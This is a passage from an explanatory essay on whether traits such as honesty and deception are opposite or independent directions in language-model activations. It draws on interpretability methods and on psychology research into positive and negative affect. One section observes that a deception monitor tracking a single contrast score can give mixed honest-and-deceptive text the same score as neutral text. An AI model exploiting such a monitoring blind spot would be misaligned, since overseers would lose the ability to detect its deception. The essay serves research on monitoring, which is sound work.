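# Are Behavioral Concepts Bipolar or Independent in Model Representations?

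## What would it mean for two traits to be opposites inside a model?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, convert text into numbers and transform those numbers through many stages of computation to predict the text that comes next. Researchers have found patterns in the intermediate numbers that correspond to traits such as deception, harmfulness and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). They use these patterns to monitor models and to change how models behave. Each of these traits has a desirable counterpart. A model could represent the counterpart as the same pattern with its sign reversed, as cold is the low end of heat. It could also represent the two traits separately, like sweetness and sourness in a dish, which can have either, both or neither.

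### Activations, directions and their uses

A model receives text as tokens, each a word or part of a word, and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token, each layer computes an activation, which is a list of numbers (3,072 in Meta's Llama 3.2 3B and 8,192 in its Llama 3.1 70B). One can treat this list as a point in a space with one dimension per number. A direction is a vector in this space. Cosine similarity depends on the angle between two vectors but not on their lengths. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at a right angle, and -1 when they are antipodal, meaning they point in opposite directions.

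Much of the research on model internals assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that concepts correspond to directions. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) splits this hypothesis into two claims. The first is that an activation is a sum in which each feature of the text contributes its strength multiplied by its own "representation vector". The second is that each feature's strength can be recovered from the dot product of the activation with a "probe vector" (the sum of their entry-by-entry products). A feature's probe vector can differ from its representation vector, which matters for the question of opposites.

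The most common way to find a direction is to take the difference in means. Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, applied this method to 1,036 pairs of a concept and its antagonist. Language models wrote 1,000 stories for each side of each pair, and the researchers subtracted the average activation on one side from the average on the other. Researchers can use such a direction to build a probe, a simple classifier that detects the concept in activations, for instance by measuring how far each activation lies along the direction.

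Researchers can also intervene while the model runs. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) gives formulas for the two main interventions. If x is an activation and r a direction of length one, steering replaces x with x + αr, where α sets the strength and a negative α pushes the other way. Ablation replaces x with x - (x·r)r, which removes x's component along r. If that component is 3, ablation leaves 0, while steering with α = -5 leaves -2. Only steering can make a positive component negative, and much of the question about opposites is what a negative component represents.

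### Three readings of "not deceptive"

"Not deceptive" can describe a text where deception doesn't come up, such as a bread recipe. It can also be a logical negation, true of every text that isn't deceptive, including the recipe, a sincere confession and an innocent mistake. Or it can mean "honest", which is a trait in its own right.

Philosophers have names for the last two. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contradiction* (2006), "She is sitting" and "She is not sitting" are contradictories because exactly one of them is true. "He is happy" and "He is sad" are contraries because they can't both be true but can both be false. Ordinary English blurs the difference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Negation* (2015), "I don't like him" usually conveys dislike, though it literally rules out only liking. So a researcher who tells a model "do not be deceptive"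 to get a neutral comparison may instead get text that makes a show of honesty.

The same entry describes a narrower kind of absence, which Aristotle called privation, in which something lacks what one would expect it to have. A chair can't see, but we don't call it blind because we never expected it to see. Similarly, a plain answer from someone with a reason to lie lacks deception where we might expect it, while a recipe lacks deception where we wouldn't. Either could serve as neutral text, but a model may not represent them the same way.

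A statement has only one contradictory, up to logical equivalence, but it can have several contraries. Volunteering the truth and openly declining to answer are both contraries of deception. For this reason, Scherbakov and colleagues treat a direction as determined by a pair of contrasting concepts, never by a single concept.

Honesty and deception may not be contraries in the strict sense. In *Lying, deception, and related concepts*, Carson defines deception roughly as intentionally causing someone to have false beliefs, and *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying* counts true but misleading statements as a form of deception. In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) call a model honest if it asserts what it thinks is true. By these definitions, a salesman who recites only facts he believes, in an order designed to mislead, is both honest and deceptive. Someone who builds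 "does not mislead" into the definition of honesty would reject the example. This disagreement is about words, but it has to be addressed first because it determines whether text with both traits can exist.

### Candidate geometries

If two traits, such as honesty and deception, are bipolar, their vectors point in opposite directions and a single number describes both, so more honesty means less deception. Sentiment and size are the usual examples. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) presents them as features that grow or shrink continuously as an activation moves along one direction. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) contrasts male and female, which form a pair, with "is an animal", which has no obvious opposite. Deception could plausibly be half of a pair or a concept with no opposite.

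At the other extreme the vectors are orthogonal, at a right angle, and each trait runs from absent to strong without affecting the other.

The oblique case lies between these, with traits that are distinct but have overlapping directions. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) provides a well-controlled example from outside the moral traits. An argument can be valid with a false conclusion or invalid with a true one, so the paper's 1,280 syllogisms cover all four combinations. In two of the models tested, the validity and plausibility directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.53 to 0.64, compared with 0.10 to 0.13 between the validity direction and the direction for an unrelated word-category task. The overlap also appeared in the models' behavior. Without step-by-step reasoning, Qwen2.5-32B correctly classified every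 valid argument with a plausible conclusion, but only 61% of valid arguments with an implausible one. Adding the plausibility vector also changed the models' judgments of validity.

Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, found similar leakage among 32 axes such as beautiful–ugly and soft–hard. Moving a word along one axis shifted the model's rating of it on other axes, in proportion to their cosine similarity with the first. They built each axis by subtracting one set of antonyms from another, so their results show how the axes relate to each other but don't show whether the model represents beautiful and ugly as two ends of one dimension.

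A last possibility is that the two traits share an axis but also have parts of their own. Honesty might be a general "good" component plus a component specific to honesty, and deception might be the reverse of that general component plus a component specific to deception. If the three components are orthogonal and equally long, the cosine similarity between the two traits is -0.5. An ordinary oblique pair could have the same similarity, so identifying a shared component requires checking whether other good and bad traits have it too.

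Some weak evidence suggests that the two poles of a concept partly share a representation. In *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026) compared the main directions that activations occupy at each pole of concepts such as sentiment. They found an overlap of about 0.50 to 0.67 on a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). The evidence is weak because the common part may have little to do with sentiment. In a later paper, *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* (2026), the same group cautions that such extra directions can reflect topic or wording.

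The two papers also use "bipolar" and "unipolar" differently. In the later paper, a bipolar comparison contrasts "This film is wonderful" with "This film is awful", while a unipolar one contrasts "This film is wonderful" with the neutral "This film lasts two hours". These terms describe what the researchers subtracted, without assuming anything about independence. The earlier paper calls the positive-minus-negative vector "unipolar", but the later paper would call it "bipolar".

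### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose a model had only two dimensions, with honesty at (1,0) and deception at (0,1), so that the two traits were fully independent. A researcher collects honest and deceptive texts, then subtracts the average deceptive activation from the average honest one. The result is the contrast direction (1,-1). The researcher can then score a text by taking the dot product of its activation with that direction.

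| Text | Activation, independent traits | Score on (1,-1) | Position on a single bipolar axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest only | (1,0) | 1 | 1 |
| Deceptive only | (0,1) | -1 | -1 |
| Neither | (0,0) | 0 | 0 |
| Both | (1,1) | 0 | 0, because the two cancel |

The scores match the single axis in every row. A probe on this direction separates honest from deceptive text perfectly, even though the two traits are geometrically independent. We should therefore expect high accuracy on a contrast pair under either hypothesis. The vectors of Scherbakov and colleagues sorted stories in a language absent from the extraction data with a median score above 0.99, where 1 is perfect. That is good evidence that the vectors capture the contrasts, but it doesn't show whether each contrast is one feature or two. Computing a separate "deception vector" by subtracting in the other order doesn't help, because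 the result, (-1,1), has a cosine similarity of -1 with the first vector by arithmetic alone. The extraction method can also bias the answer in subtler ways.

The bottom two rows are a problem for monitoring, because a monitor that tracks only this score would give the misleading salesman the same zero as a bread recipe. The distinction also matters for steering. Subtracting one unit of deception from a neutral text at (0,0) makes the text honest if the axis is bipolar, but if the traits are independent, it moves the text to (0,-1). Honesty is still zero at that point, which may not correspond to anything the model computes on real text.

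An intermediate cosine similarity doesn't settle whether two traits are opposites either. Let honesty be (1,0) and deception (-0.6,0.8), so that their cosine similarity is -0.6. The probe vector (1,0.75) gives 1 for honesty and exactly 0 for deception, while (0,1.25) does the reverse. Text containing both traits is at (0.4,0.8), where both probes give 1. Garg and colleagues make the general point that, for a clean reading, a trait's probe vector must be nearly orthogonal to the other trait's representation vector, but the two representation vectors can be at almost any angle to each other. Separating the traits gets harder as their representation vectors approach opposite directions. At a cosine similarity of -0.99, the honesty probe has to be about seven times as long as the honesty vector, so it also magnifies any irrelevant variation along its direction. At exactly -1, no probe can give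 1 for honesty and 0 for deception.

### Tests that can tell the geometries apart

The easiest test is to check whether neutral text lies on the line between the two poles. Measured from the neutral average, honest and deceptive text point in opposite directions if there is one axis, and at a right angle if the traits are orthogonal. Checking only that neutral text scores midway between the poles isn't enough, because it does so in both columns of the table.

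Subtracting the neutral average is essential because the zero point of activation space has no special meaning. If every activation carried a constant offset of (10,10), the orthogonal pair above would sit at (11,10) and (10,11), with a cosine similarity of 0.995. A bipolar pair at (11,10) and (9,10) would have the same similarity. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues note that the average of a neutral collection can differ from zero. The test's reliability therefore depends on the choice of neutral text, and using the recipe may give a different result from using the plain answer from someone tempted to lie.

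A more direct approach is to look for coactivation, where both traits are present at once. This requires text that has both traits, and a detector for each that wasn't built by contrasting it with the other. Sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite activations as sums of a few learned directions, can provide such detectors. The four-way design of Bertolazzi and colleagues (honest only, deceptive only, both, and neither) would be a good template. Researchers should measure coactivation at each token, because averaging over a story with an honest first half and a deceptive second half would show both traits even if they never occurred together.

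Steering offers a causal test if it starts from neutral text. If the starting text is deceptive, subtracting one unit of deception yields neutral text whether the traits are opposites or independent. Honesty and deception need separate ratings, so that a fall in one doesn't automatically count as a rise in the other. The test also needs a direction that contrasts deception with neutral text, rather than with honesty. Scherbakov and colleagues successfully steered toward each of two antagonists by flipping the sign of one vector. With a plus sign, Qwen3-8B offered to discuss its limitations, and with a minus sign it called itself "the ultimate genius". But a vector made from both poles includes both traits with opposite signs, so independent traits would respond in the same way.

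The remaining test is to remove one trait and check whether the other remains. Zou and colleagues class removal experiments as tests of necessity, which give stronger evidence than a probe's correlation. If the traits are orthogonal, ablating the deception direction (0,1) leaves honest text at (1,0) unchanged. If they share a single axis, this ablation also erases honesty. In the oblique example, honest text keeps 64% of its component along the honesty direction. Ablating the contrast vector (1,-1) is again misleading because it moves both honest and deceptive text to (0.5,0.5), which looks like the loss of a shared axis even though the traits are independent.

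Ablation could also reduce honesty by damaging the model in general. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) notes that nothing guarantees an ablated activation will still be meaningful, and reports a model that produced nonsense after ablation. Checking that unrelated abilities survive, and that ablating a random direction does less harm, would help rule out general damage.

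## What did psychologists learn when they asked this about good and bad feelings?

Psychologists have argued since the 1950s about whether pleasant and unpleasant feelings, which they call affect, are two ends of one dimension or two separate dimensions. Nowlis and Bradburn, who were among the first to study the question with questionnaires, favored a single dimension, as common sense does. But *Independence and Bipolarity in the Structure of Current Affect* (Feldman Barrett and Russell, 1998) reports that Nowlis and Bradburn's data suggested two, because how happy people were didn't predict how sad they were, even at the same moment. The answer matters in practice because cheering up a distressed person removes the distress if the two feelings are opposites, but could leave it unchanged if they are independent.

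### The case for independence

Much of the later evidence for independence came from the Positive and Negative Affect Schedule (PANAS), a questionnaire that Watson, Clark and Tellegen published in 1988. Respondents rate how well each of 20 adjectives describes them, from "not at all" to "extremely". Ten adjectives make up the positive score: active, alert, attentive, determined, enthusiastic, excited, inspired, interested, proud and strong. The other ten make up the negative score: afraid, ashamed, distressed, guilty, hostile, irritable, jittery, nervous, scared and upset.

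The two scores correlate only weakly, and the questionnaire's creators described the dimensions behind them as orthogonal. Carroll, Yik and colleagues recount in *On the Psychometric Principles of Affect* that Watson and Clark generalized this result in 1997. One of the "two fundamental psychometric principles" they announced was that feelings of opposite valence tend to have only a weak negative correlation.

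The weakness of this evidence is the choice of adjectives. The positive list has no "happy", "contented" or "serene", and the negative list has no "sad" or "depressed". Nearly every word on both lists describes someone who is stirred up.

### One space, two sets of axes

Feldman Barrett and Russell argued that words for feelings differ in arousal (how energized or sleepy someone is) as well as in valence. Let x be pleasantness and y arousal, each scaled to have a variance of 1. The positive PANAS score is then roughly x + y, and the negative score roughly -x + y. The cross terms in their covariance cancel, leaving the variance of y minus the variance of x, which is 1 - 1 = 0. The two scores are therefore uncorrelated under this approximation, even though pleasantness (x) and unpleasantness (-x) are perfect opposites.

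| State | Pleasantness (x) | Arousal (y) | x + y | -x + y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excited | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Tense | -1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Calm | 1 | -1 | 0 | -2 |
| Bored | -1 | -1 | -2 | 0 |

The last two columns contain the same information as the two before them. Dividing them by √2 gives the coordinates on axes turned 45 degrees from the originals, like describing a position by how far northeast and northwest it is instead of how far north and east. The turned axes are also bipolar, with excitement opposite boredom and tension opposite calm. Excitement and tension are 90 degrees apart, so they are not opposites in meaning.

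How well these axes fit people's ratings can't show which pair is more basic. In a study of 316 students, Feldman Barrett and Russell found that valence and arousal accounted for 81% and 90% of the variance in the two turned dimensions. When they reversed the analysis, the turned dimensions accounted for 87% of the variance in valence and 82% in arousal.

The PANAS scales were not quite independent. The measured angle between them was about 115 degrees, which corresponds to a correlation of -0.42. The positive scale was 45 degrees from pure pleasantness, as the theory predicted, but the negative scale was only about 20 degrees from pure unpleasantness.

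The labels "positive affect" and "negative affect" added to the confusion. Feldman Barrett and Russell imagined older researchers who equate positive affect with tranquility and build a scale from words such as "relaxed" and "calm". Scores on this scale would be nearly independent of the PANAS positive score, even though both would be called "positive affect".

The same study compared pleasant and unpleasant feelings directly and estimated a correlation of -0.93 after correcting for measurement error. This suggests near-perfect bipolarity, though some of it may come from the wording. The pleasant statements included "I am happy" and "I am satisfied", and the unpleasant ones included "I am unhappy" and "I'm dissatisfied". Agreeing with both statements in such a pair would be close to a contradiction, so contraries such as "happy" and "sad" would have been a harder test.

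### Why opposites don't have to correlate at -1

In *On the bipolarity of positive and negative affect* (1999), Russell and Carroll argued that most researchers were wrong to assume that opposites should always have a correlation near -1. They should if each scale covers the whole dimension, from very sad to very happy, but not if one scale runs from "not happy" to "very happy" and the other from "not sad" to "very sad", with neutral feelings at the bottom of both.

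To see why, suppose that a person's mood is a single number Z, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Positive values are happy and negative values are sad. A happiness scale with neutral at the bottom records H, which equals Z when Z is positive and 0 otherwise. A sadness scale records S, which equals -Z when Z is negative and 0 otherwise. The correlation follows in four steps:

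1. The mean of H is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. By symmetry, S has the same mean.
2. The mean of H² is 1/2, because Z² has a mean of 1 and H keeps half of it. The variance of H is therefore 1/2 - 1/(2π), or about 0.341, and S has the same variance.
3. H times S is always 0, because nobody is above and below neutral at once. The covariance is therefore 0 - 1/(2π), or about -0.159.
4. The correlation is -0.159 divided by 0.341, or about -0.467. The exact value is -1/(π - 1).

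Happiness and sadness are perfect opposites in this example, yet their correlation is less than halfway from 0 to -1. A correlation measures how closely the points in a plot follow a straight line. These points form an L, because anyone who is at all happy has zero sadness, and vice versa.

The figure of -0.467 also depends on the average mood being neutral. The same calculation gives about -0.40 if the average person is one standard deviation above neutral, and about -0.23 at two standard deviations, so perfect opposites can look nearly independent when one of them is rare.

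Tellegen, Watson and Clark had earlier proposed that correlations from -1 to -0.71 indicate bipolarity and those from -0.70 to 0 indicate independence. By that rule, the perfect opposites in the example would count as independent.

A scale from sad to happy would restore the correlation of -1, but it would also settle the question in advance, because respondents could not report both feelings. Russell and Carroll (1999), in *The Phoenix of Bipolarity*, pointed out that most earlier tests had required both separate scales and a correlation near -1, which are incompatible.

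### Errors, ambiguous scales and long time spans

Measurement error weakens the correlation further. Random error in two scales multiplies the true correlation by the square root of the product of their reliabilities (the share of each scale's variance that isn't error). With reliabilities of 0.8, the -0.467 becomes -0.37. Some respondents also tend to agree with questionnaire items regardless of content, which raises their scores on both scales and makes the correlation less negative. In one study that Feldman Barrett and Russell describe, Green, Goldman and Salovey (1993) observed a correlation of -0.25 between happiness and sadness. After correcting for both kinds of error, they estimated it at -0.84.

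These corrections account for error convincingly, but they don't remove the effect of the scale's format. If respondents had treated "not at all happy" as neutral, correcting for error should have brought the correlation to around -0.47, not -0.84 or -0.93. Many respondents probably treated the low end as unhappy. Carroll and Russell found direct evidence of this when they asked people to label the blank points on a seven-point scale from "not happy" to "happy". Everyone gave the lowest blank point a negative label such as "sad" or "bad", and most placed neutral near the middle. So respondents can read a seemingly one-sided scale as bipolar, which makes the strongest correlations in favor of bipolarity less decisive than they appear.

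The time span that ratings cover also matters. Suppose Ann's mood alternates between +2 and -2, while Ben's alternates between +0.5 and -0.5. Neither ever feels good and bad at once. Averaged over a month, Ann scores 1 on both happiness and sadness, and Ben scores 0.25 on both. Across a group of people like them, average happiness and average sadness would have a perfect positive correlation. Russell and Carroll concluded that any correlation between such averages is consistent with bipolarity, so only ratings of a single moment can test it. Asking people to recall the past month also introduces memory distortions.

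### What remained in dispute

In their comment, *Issues in the dimensional structure of affect* (1999), Watson and Tellegen agreed that several factors, including the use of a separate scale for each feeling, can obscure the bipolarity of some pairs of feelings. According to Russell and Carroll's reply, Watson and Tellegen also accepted a bipolar dimension from happy to unhappy and said they had never claimed otherwise. They renamed their dimensions "positive activation" and "negative activation", where activation means arousal. Both sides could now say that pleasant feelings are the opposite of unpleasant ones, while excitement is roughly independent of panic.

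The remaining disagreement seems more substantive than Russell and Carroll suggested when they called it mostly a matter of words. Watson and Tellegen expected sadness to fall steadily as happiness rises, which would leave a moderately happy person a little sad, while Russell and Carroll expected any happiness at all to rule out sadness. Surveys can test these predictions, which differ on whether people can have both feelings at once.

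### Two systems behind one choice

Cacioppo and Berntson had proposed in 1994 that the apparent single dimension comes from two underlying systems. In their evaluative space model, one system responds to what is rewarding in a situation and the other to what is threatening. Cacioppo, Gardner and Berntson (1999), in *The Affect System Has Parallel and Integrative Processing Components*, describe three ways in which the systems can change together:

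- In reciprocal activation, one rises as the other falls, which looks like movement along a single axis.
- In uncoupled activation, only one of them changes.
- In nonreciprocal activation, both rise or both fall.

They also offered an evolutionary argument for two systems. Each system can rise, fall or stay the same, so together they allow nine combinations. If the systems always moved in opposite directions, only three would remain, and one system could produce them. The argument makes two systems plausible, but it can't establish that they exist, because evolution doesn't always produce the simplest design.

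An animal can't approach food and retreat from it at the same time, so the two systems have to feed into one decision. Cacioppo and colleagues therefore expect behavior and the attitudes that guide it to look bipolar, even if the processes behind them are separate. As a result, indifference and ambivalence can look the same from outside. An animal may hold still because it cares about neither the food nor the danger, or because it cares strongly about both.

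The model also gives the two systems different response curves. The positive system is slightly stronger when there is little input of either kind (the positivity offset), so an animal will explore an unfamiliar but quiet place. The negative system responds more steeply as input increases (the negativity bias). Equal amounts of good and bad therefore don't generally cancel. If, for example, the positive response were 1 plus the amount of reward and the negative response were twice the amount of threat, the balance would be +1 with no reward or threat, 0 with one unit of each, and -2 with three units of each.

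Some of the best evidence that good and bad feelings come from two systems comes from animals. *Can People Feel Happy and Sad at the Same Time?* (Larsen, McGraw and Cacioppo, 2001) cites an experiment by Berridge and Grill in which rats tasted a mixture of sugar and bitter quinine. The rats alternated rapidly between the facial reactions to each taste. If good and bad were opposite ends of one scale, the tastes should have offset each other and produced a weak reaction or none. But alternating reactions aren't simultaneous, and Russell and Feldman Barrett replied that a reaction to a stimulus can be mixed even if a person's overall emotional state can't.

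### Happy and sad at the same time

Larsen and colleagues tested overall emotional states in three situations likely to make people both happy and sad. One was the end of *Life Is Beautiful*, a film in which a father uses comedy to protect his son in a concentration camp. The others were the day students moved out of their dormitories and graduation day. They compared people in each situation with different people before the film or on an ordinary day.

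Psychologists used a format that Carroll and Russell designed to prevent the ambiguity described above. People first answered yes or no to a question such as "Do you feel happy?", and only those who answered yes rated how strong the feeling was. In Carroll and Russell's own study, 11% of people reported feeling both happy and sad.

| Situation | People in comparison group | Both happy and sad | People in emotional situation | Both happy and sad |
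|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Life Is Beautiful* | 70 | 10% | 107 | 44% |
| Moving out | 92 | 16% | 100 | 54% |
| Graduation | 49 | 20% | 66 | 50% |

Careless answering can't easily explain the increase. People who tick boxes at random, or agree with everything, should also report feeling both calm and tense, or both excited and depressed. Those combinations didn't become significantly more common in any of the three situations, and the share who felt both relaxed and stressed fell from 38% to 20% on move-out day.

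Larsen and colleagues also considered whether each question might have briefly called up the feeling it asked about, so that people were never happy and sad at the same instant. They replied that most people have reasons for both feelings on any day, so the questions should have had the same effect in the comparison groups. This is reasonable, but it doesn't rule out rapid alternation, because a questionnaire that takes a minute can't distinguish simultaneous feelings from ones that alternate every few seconds.

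Another result favors the bipolar view. The share of people who felt both pleased and displeased barely rose, from 6% before the film to 8% after it. Larsen and colleagues suggest that people may have used those words to judge the film rather than describe their mood. A defender of bipolarity could say instead that "pleased" and "displeased" are purer measures of valence, while happiness and sadness are richer emotions that can overlap.

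Even so, the strict bipolar claim allows no exceptions, and about half of the people in these situations appear to be exceptions. Larsen and colleagues still concluded that feelings are usually bipolar in ordinary conditions, which fits their view that mixed states are unstable and tend not to last.

### Are "happy" and "sad" opposites at all?

Rafaeli and Revelle (2006), in *A premature consensus*, questioned whether happiness and sadness are opposites even on ordinary days. They analyzed nine years of data in which 3,896 students rated their current mood on about 70 adjectives. Ratings of "happy" and "sad" had a correlation of -0.23. In a two-dimensional map of all the words, these two were 120 degrees apart, while "active" and "inactive" were 186 degrees apart, close to the 180 expected of opposites.

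The correlation of -0.23 between "happy" and "sad" is weak evidence by itself that they aren't opposites. Few students were sad, and perfect opposites can produce this correlation when the average mood is well above neutral. The comparison with other words is better evidence. Fifteen other words had a stronger negative correlation with "happy" than "sad" did, and thirteen still did when Rafaeli and Revelle used a type of correlation that allows for lopsided answers. If sadness were the opposite of happiness, "sad" should have had one of the strongest negative correlations.

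Rafaeli and Revelle also ran two experiments, with 164 and 160 students, in which each student watched a sad, frightening, neutral or happy clip of about nine minutes. In the first experiment, the frightening clip (from *Halloween*) lowered happiness compared with the neutral clip but left sadness unchanged. In the second, it lowered sadness, and happiness tended to fall too. They took this as evidence that happiness and sadness can change separately.

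A single axis could produce the first result, though, because someone who moves from happy to neutral loses happiness without gaining sadness, as in the L-shaped plot. A single axis could also produce the second result if the film moved both happy and sad viewers toward neutral. Group averages can't rule this out, so people's reports of feeling both happy and sad in Larsen and colleagues' surveys remain the more direct challenge to bipolarity.

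### A geometry that holds both models

*Identifying the Representational Structure of Affect Using fMRI* describes the two main models, which seem to contradict each other. In the valence–arousal model, positivity and negativity are opposite ends of one scale, valence, which doesn't predict arousal. In the positivity–negativity model, positivity and negativity don't predict each other, but together they predict arousal.

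Both accounts could describe the same data. Let P and N be the strengths of positive and negative feeling, neither of which can be below zero. If valence is P - N and arousal is P + N, valence always lies between -arousal and +arousal. The possible states therefore fill a triangle that starts at a point of no feeling and widens as arousal increases. If people never have mixed feelings, every state lies on one of the triangle's two sloping edges. Mixed feelings lie between those edges. Someone with P = 3 and N = 3 has a valence of 0, like a person who feels nothing, but an arousal of 6.

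In *A Mathematical Model Captures the Structure of Subjective Affect* (2017), Mattek, Wolford and Whalen proposed an account of this type, in which the relationship between the dimensions depends on how ambiguous the valence is. The simple version above has trouble with serenity, which can be very pleasant but not at all arousing. P + N is closer to the total intensity of feeling than to how awake or energized someone is. Replication Index's *The Relationship between Positive Affect and Negative Affect* (2023) describes the wider dispute as unresolved.

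### Tests for anyone studying opposites

Several of these lessons carry over to language models. One is to calculate the correlation that a bipolar account predicts for the chosen method before looking at the data. Two detectors that can't go below zero should have a correlation of about -0.47 if they track the two ends of a balanced axis. If deception is rare in the text, its expected correlation with honesty may be only -0.2, and a researcher expecting -1 would wrongly conclude that the two are independent. A scatter plot is more informative than the correlation, because if the two are true opposites, no points will appear in the corner where both are high.

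Another is to check for a second property that both traits share. Vectors for excitement and panic in a language model could be almost orthogonal just because both involve high arousal, even if the model represents pleasant and unpleasant as exact opposites. To guard against this, researchers can compare each trait with several candidate opposites, as Rafaeli and Revelle did, and include a pair like active–inactive that is known to behave as an axis. They should also avoid pairs in which one description only adds "not" or "un-" to the other.

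The search for coactivation needs material likely to evoke both opposites, since Larsen and colleagues found few mixed feelings on ordinary days. It also needs control pairs, to distinguish a real rise in joint detections from a rise in noise. Bipolar behavior is weak evidence of a bipolar representation, because a model may have to either answer a question or decline it even if separate features inside it promote each.

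## Does the way a direction is measured decide the answer?

A questionnaire scale that runs from "sad" to "happy" treats the two feelings as opposites before anyone answers it. Some standard methods for finding directions in language models treat traits the same way. Other methods make real opposites look unrelated.

### One vector for two traits

The persona-vector method is a common way to find directions for character traits. According to *Steer Like the LLM* (2026), it uses five instructions that elicit a trait, five that elicit the opposite behavior, and a set of questions that the model answers under both. The trait's vector is the difference in means between the two conditions. *Persona Matters* (2026) adds a trait vector to make a model "more evil" and subtracts it to make the model "more good". This defines good as the negation of evil, as in the two-dimensional example.

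*Evaluating LLM Alignment With Human Trust Models* (2026) applies this kind of subtraction to 30 concepts in GPT-J-6B, using statements of the opposite behavior for each, and then compares the 30 vectors. As with Kozlowski and Boutyline's axes, the results show how the contrasts relate to each other, but not whether the two ends of a contrast are opposites.

Testing whether two traits are opposites requires a separate vector for each, measured from a third point, and the choice of that point can determine the result.

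### What arithmetic alone produces

Measuring two traits from their common mean always makes their directions opposite. Let a and b be the average activations for the two traits, so that their common mean is (a + b)/2. Subtracting it leaves (a - b)/2 for one trait and -(a - b)/2 for the other, and the cosine similarity of these is -1 whenever a and b differ. This result can't show that honesty and deception are opposites, because unrelated traits such as honesty and speaking French would give the same value.

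The same problem occurs in brain research. In *The consequences of subtracting the mean pattern in fMRI multivariate correlation analyses*, Garrido, Vaziri-Pashkam and colleagues (2013) simulated the responses of 100 points in the brain to faces and to houses. Subtracting the mean pattern changed the correlation between the two response patterns from 0.3 to -1.

Splitting the data doesn't solve this. Garrido and colleagues also subtracted the mean separately from each half of their simulated data, then compared the halves. Before the subtraction, face patterns correlated at 0.7 across the halves, and every other pair at 0.3. Afterward, the face-face and house-house correlations were equal, and the face-house correlation was the negative of that value. With these inputs, the two values should be about 0.29 and -0.29. A reader who saw only the second value might take it for a modest but real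 opposition. Garrido and colleagues warn that some brain researchers had interpreted such negative correlations as opposing patterns of activity.

The built-in value shrinks as the number of traits grows. Suppose a researcher centers k averages on their common mean, and that the resulting vectors all have length L and the same cosine c with each other. Centered vectors add up to zero, so the squared length of their sum is also zero:

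kL² + k(k - 1)cL² = 0, which gives c = -1/(k - 1).

This cosine is -0.5 for three traits, -0.125 for nine and about -0.03 for thirty. Real averages aren't equally spaced, so individual cosines will differ from these values. But the dot products between different traits still sum to a negative number, so at least one pair will look opposed.

The alternative is to subtract a neutral baseline, which has its own bias if both traits share the baseline. Suppose two unrelated traits, measured from the true neutral point, have vectors a and b at a right angle, each with squared length T. The researcher's estimate of neutral is off by an error e, which has squared length E and is at a right angle to both a and b. The measured vectors are then a - e and b - e. Their dot product is E, because e appears in both, and each has squared length T + E, so their cosine is E/(T + E). If the error is as large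 as the trait vectors, two unrelated traits get a cosine of +0.5.

The same error has a worse effect on real opposites. If b = -a, the measured cosine is (E - T)/(E + T), which is 0 when E equals T, so a bad enough baseline can make perfect opposites look independent.

### Shared baselines in practice

Besides random error, anything that separates the neutral texts from both sets of trait texts, such as their topic or style, can cause this bias, because it enters both vectors in the same way. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, demonstrated this in OLMo-2 1B, a small open model, with probes for six non-moral concepts: sentiment, register, grammaticality, tense, number and topic. Their directions had an average cosine of 0.53 when all six concepts shared one pool of 40 neutral statements, and 0.013 when each concept had its own neutral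 sentences, matched to its examples. The first average is close to the +0.5 derived above, but probably by coincidence, because the directions seem to have shared a real difference between marked and plain text.

The original model can also serve as the shared baseline. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026), researchers trained 24 copies of Qwen3-8B-Base, each on a different trait. They measured each trait's direction as the difference between the trained copy's average activation and the original model's on 50 neutral prompts. All 276 pairs of directions had positive cosines, from 0.09 to 0.84, even where the traits were behavioral opposites. The paper attributes this largely to a component that all the trained copies shared, which made up about 52% of each direction's norm.

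How much opposition this component could hide depends on what the 52% refers to. If it is a share of squared length, the component adds about 0.52 to a typical cosine, and removing it could leave the pair whose cosine is 0.09 with a cosine of about -0.9. If it is a share of length, the component adds only 0.27, and removing it would leave that pair at about -0.25. So some of these traits could be opposites even though none of the measured cosines are negative.

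Omitting the baseline doesn't solve the problem either. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) reports that raw cosine similarity is a poor way to tell antonyms from synonyms, although probes trained on the activations can separate them.

Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues provide another example of how much centering matters. In their later paper, they tested whether directions learned from both poles of a concept capture new examples of the contrast better than directions learned from the positive pole alone. Using both poles did better in all 15 combinations of model and concept when they centered each set on its own mean, but in only four when they used the same center throughout.

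### A test with three sets of text

A fairer test keeps honest, deceptive and neutral texts separate, and avoids using any neutral text twice:

1. Collect the three sets on the same topics. Split the honest and deceptive sets into halves and the neutral set into quarters.
2. Average each part, and subtract a different neutral quarter from each half. This gives two honesty vectors and two deception vectors that have no text in common.
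3. Compute the cosine between the two honesty vectors, and between the two deception vectors. These split-half baselines show how well each measurement agrees with a repeat of itself.
4. Multiply the two baselines and take the square root. The result is the noise ceiling, the largest cosine (ignoring sign) that noise this strong would allow even for exact opposites.
5. Average the four cosines between an honesty vector and a deception vector, then divide by the ceiling.

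Suppose the true honesty and deception vectors each have squared length 1 and a cosine of -0.6. Random error adds 0.25 to the squared length of every half and every neutral quarter. Each measured vector then has squared length 1.5, of which 1 is signal, so both split-half baselines and the ceiling are 1/1.5, or 0.67. In a space with thousands of dimensions, independent errors are almost orthogonal, so they barely affect the dot product. The measured cosine is therefore -0.6/1.5, or -0.40, and dividing by 0.67 recovers the true -0.60.

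If both vectors had been computed with the same neutral quarter, its error would have added 0.25 to the dot product, giving -0.35/1.5, or -0.23. The table shows the same calculation for unrelated traits and exact opposites.

| Method | Unrelated (true cosine 0) | Partly opposed (-0.6) | Exact opposites (-1) |
|---|---|---|---|
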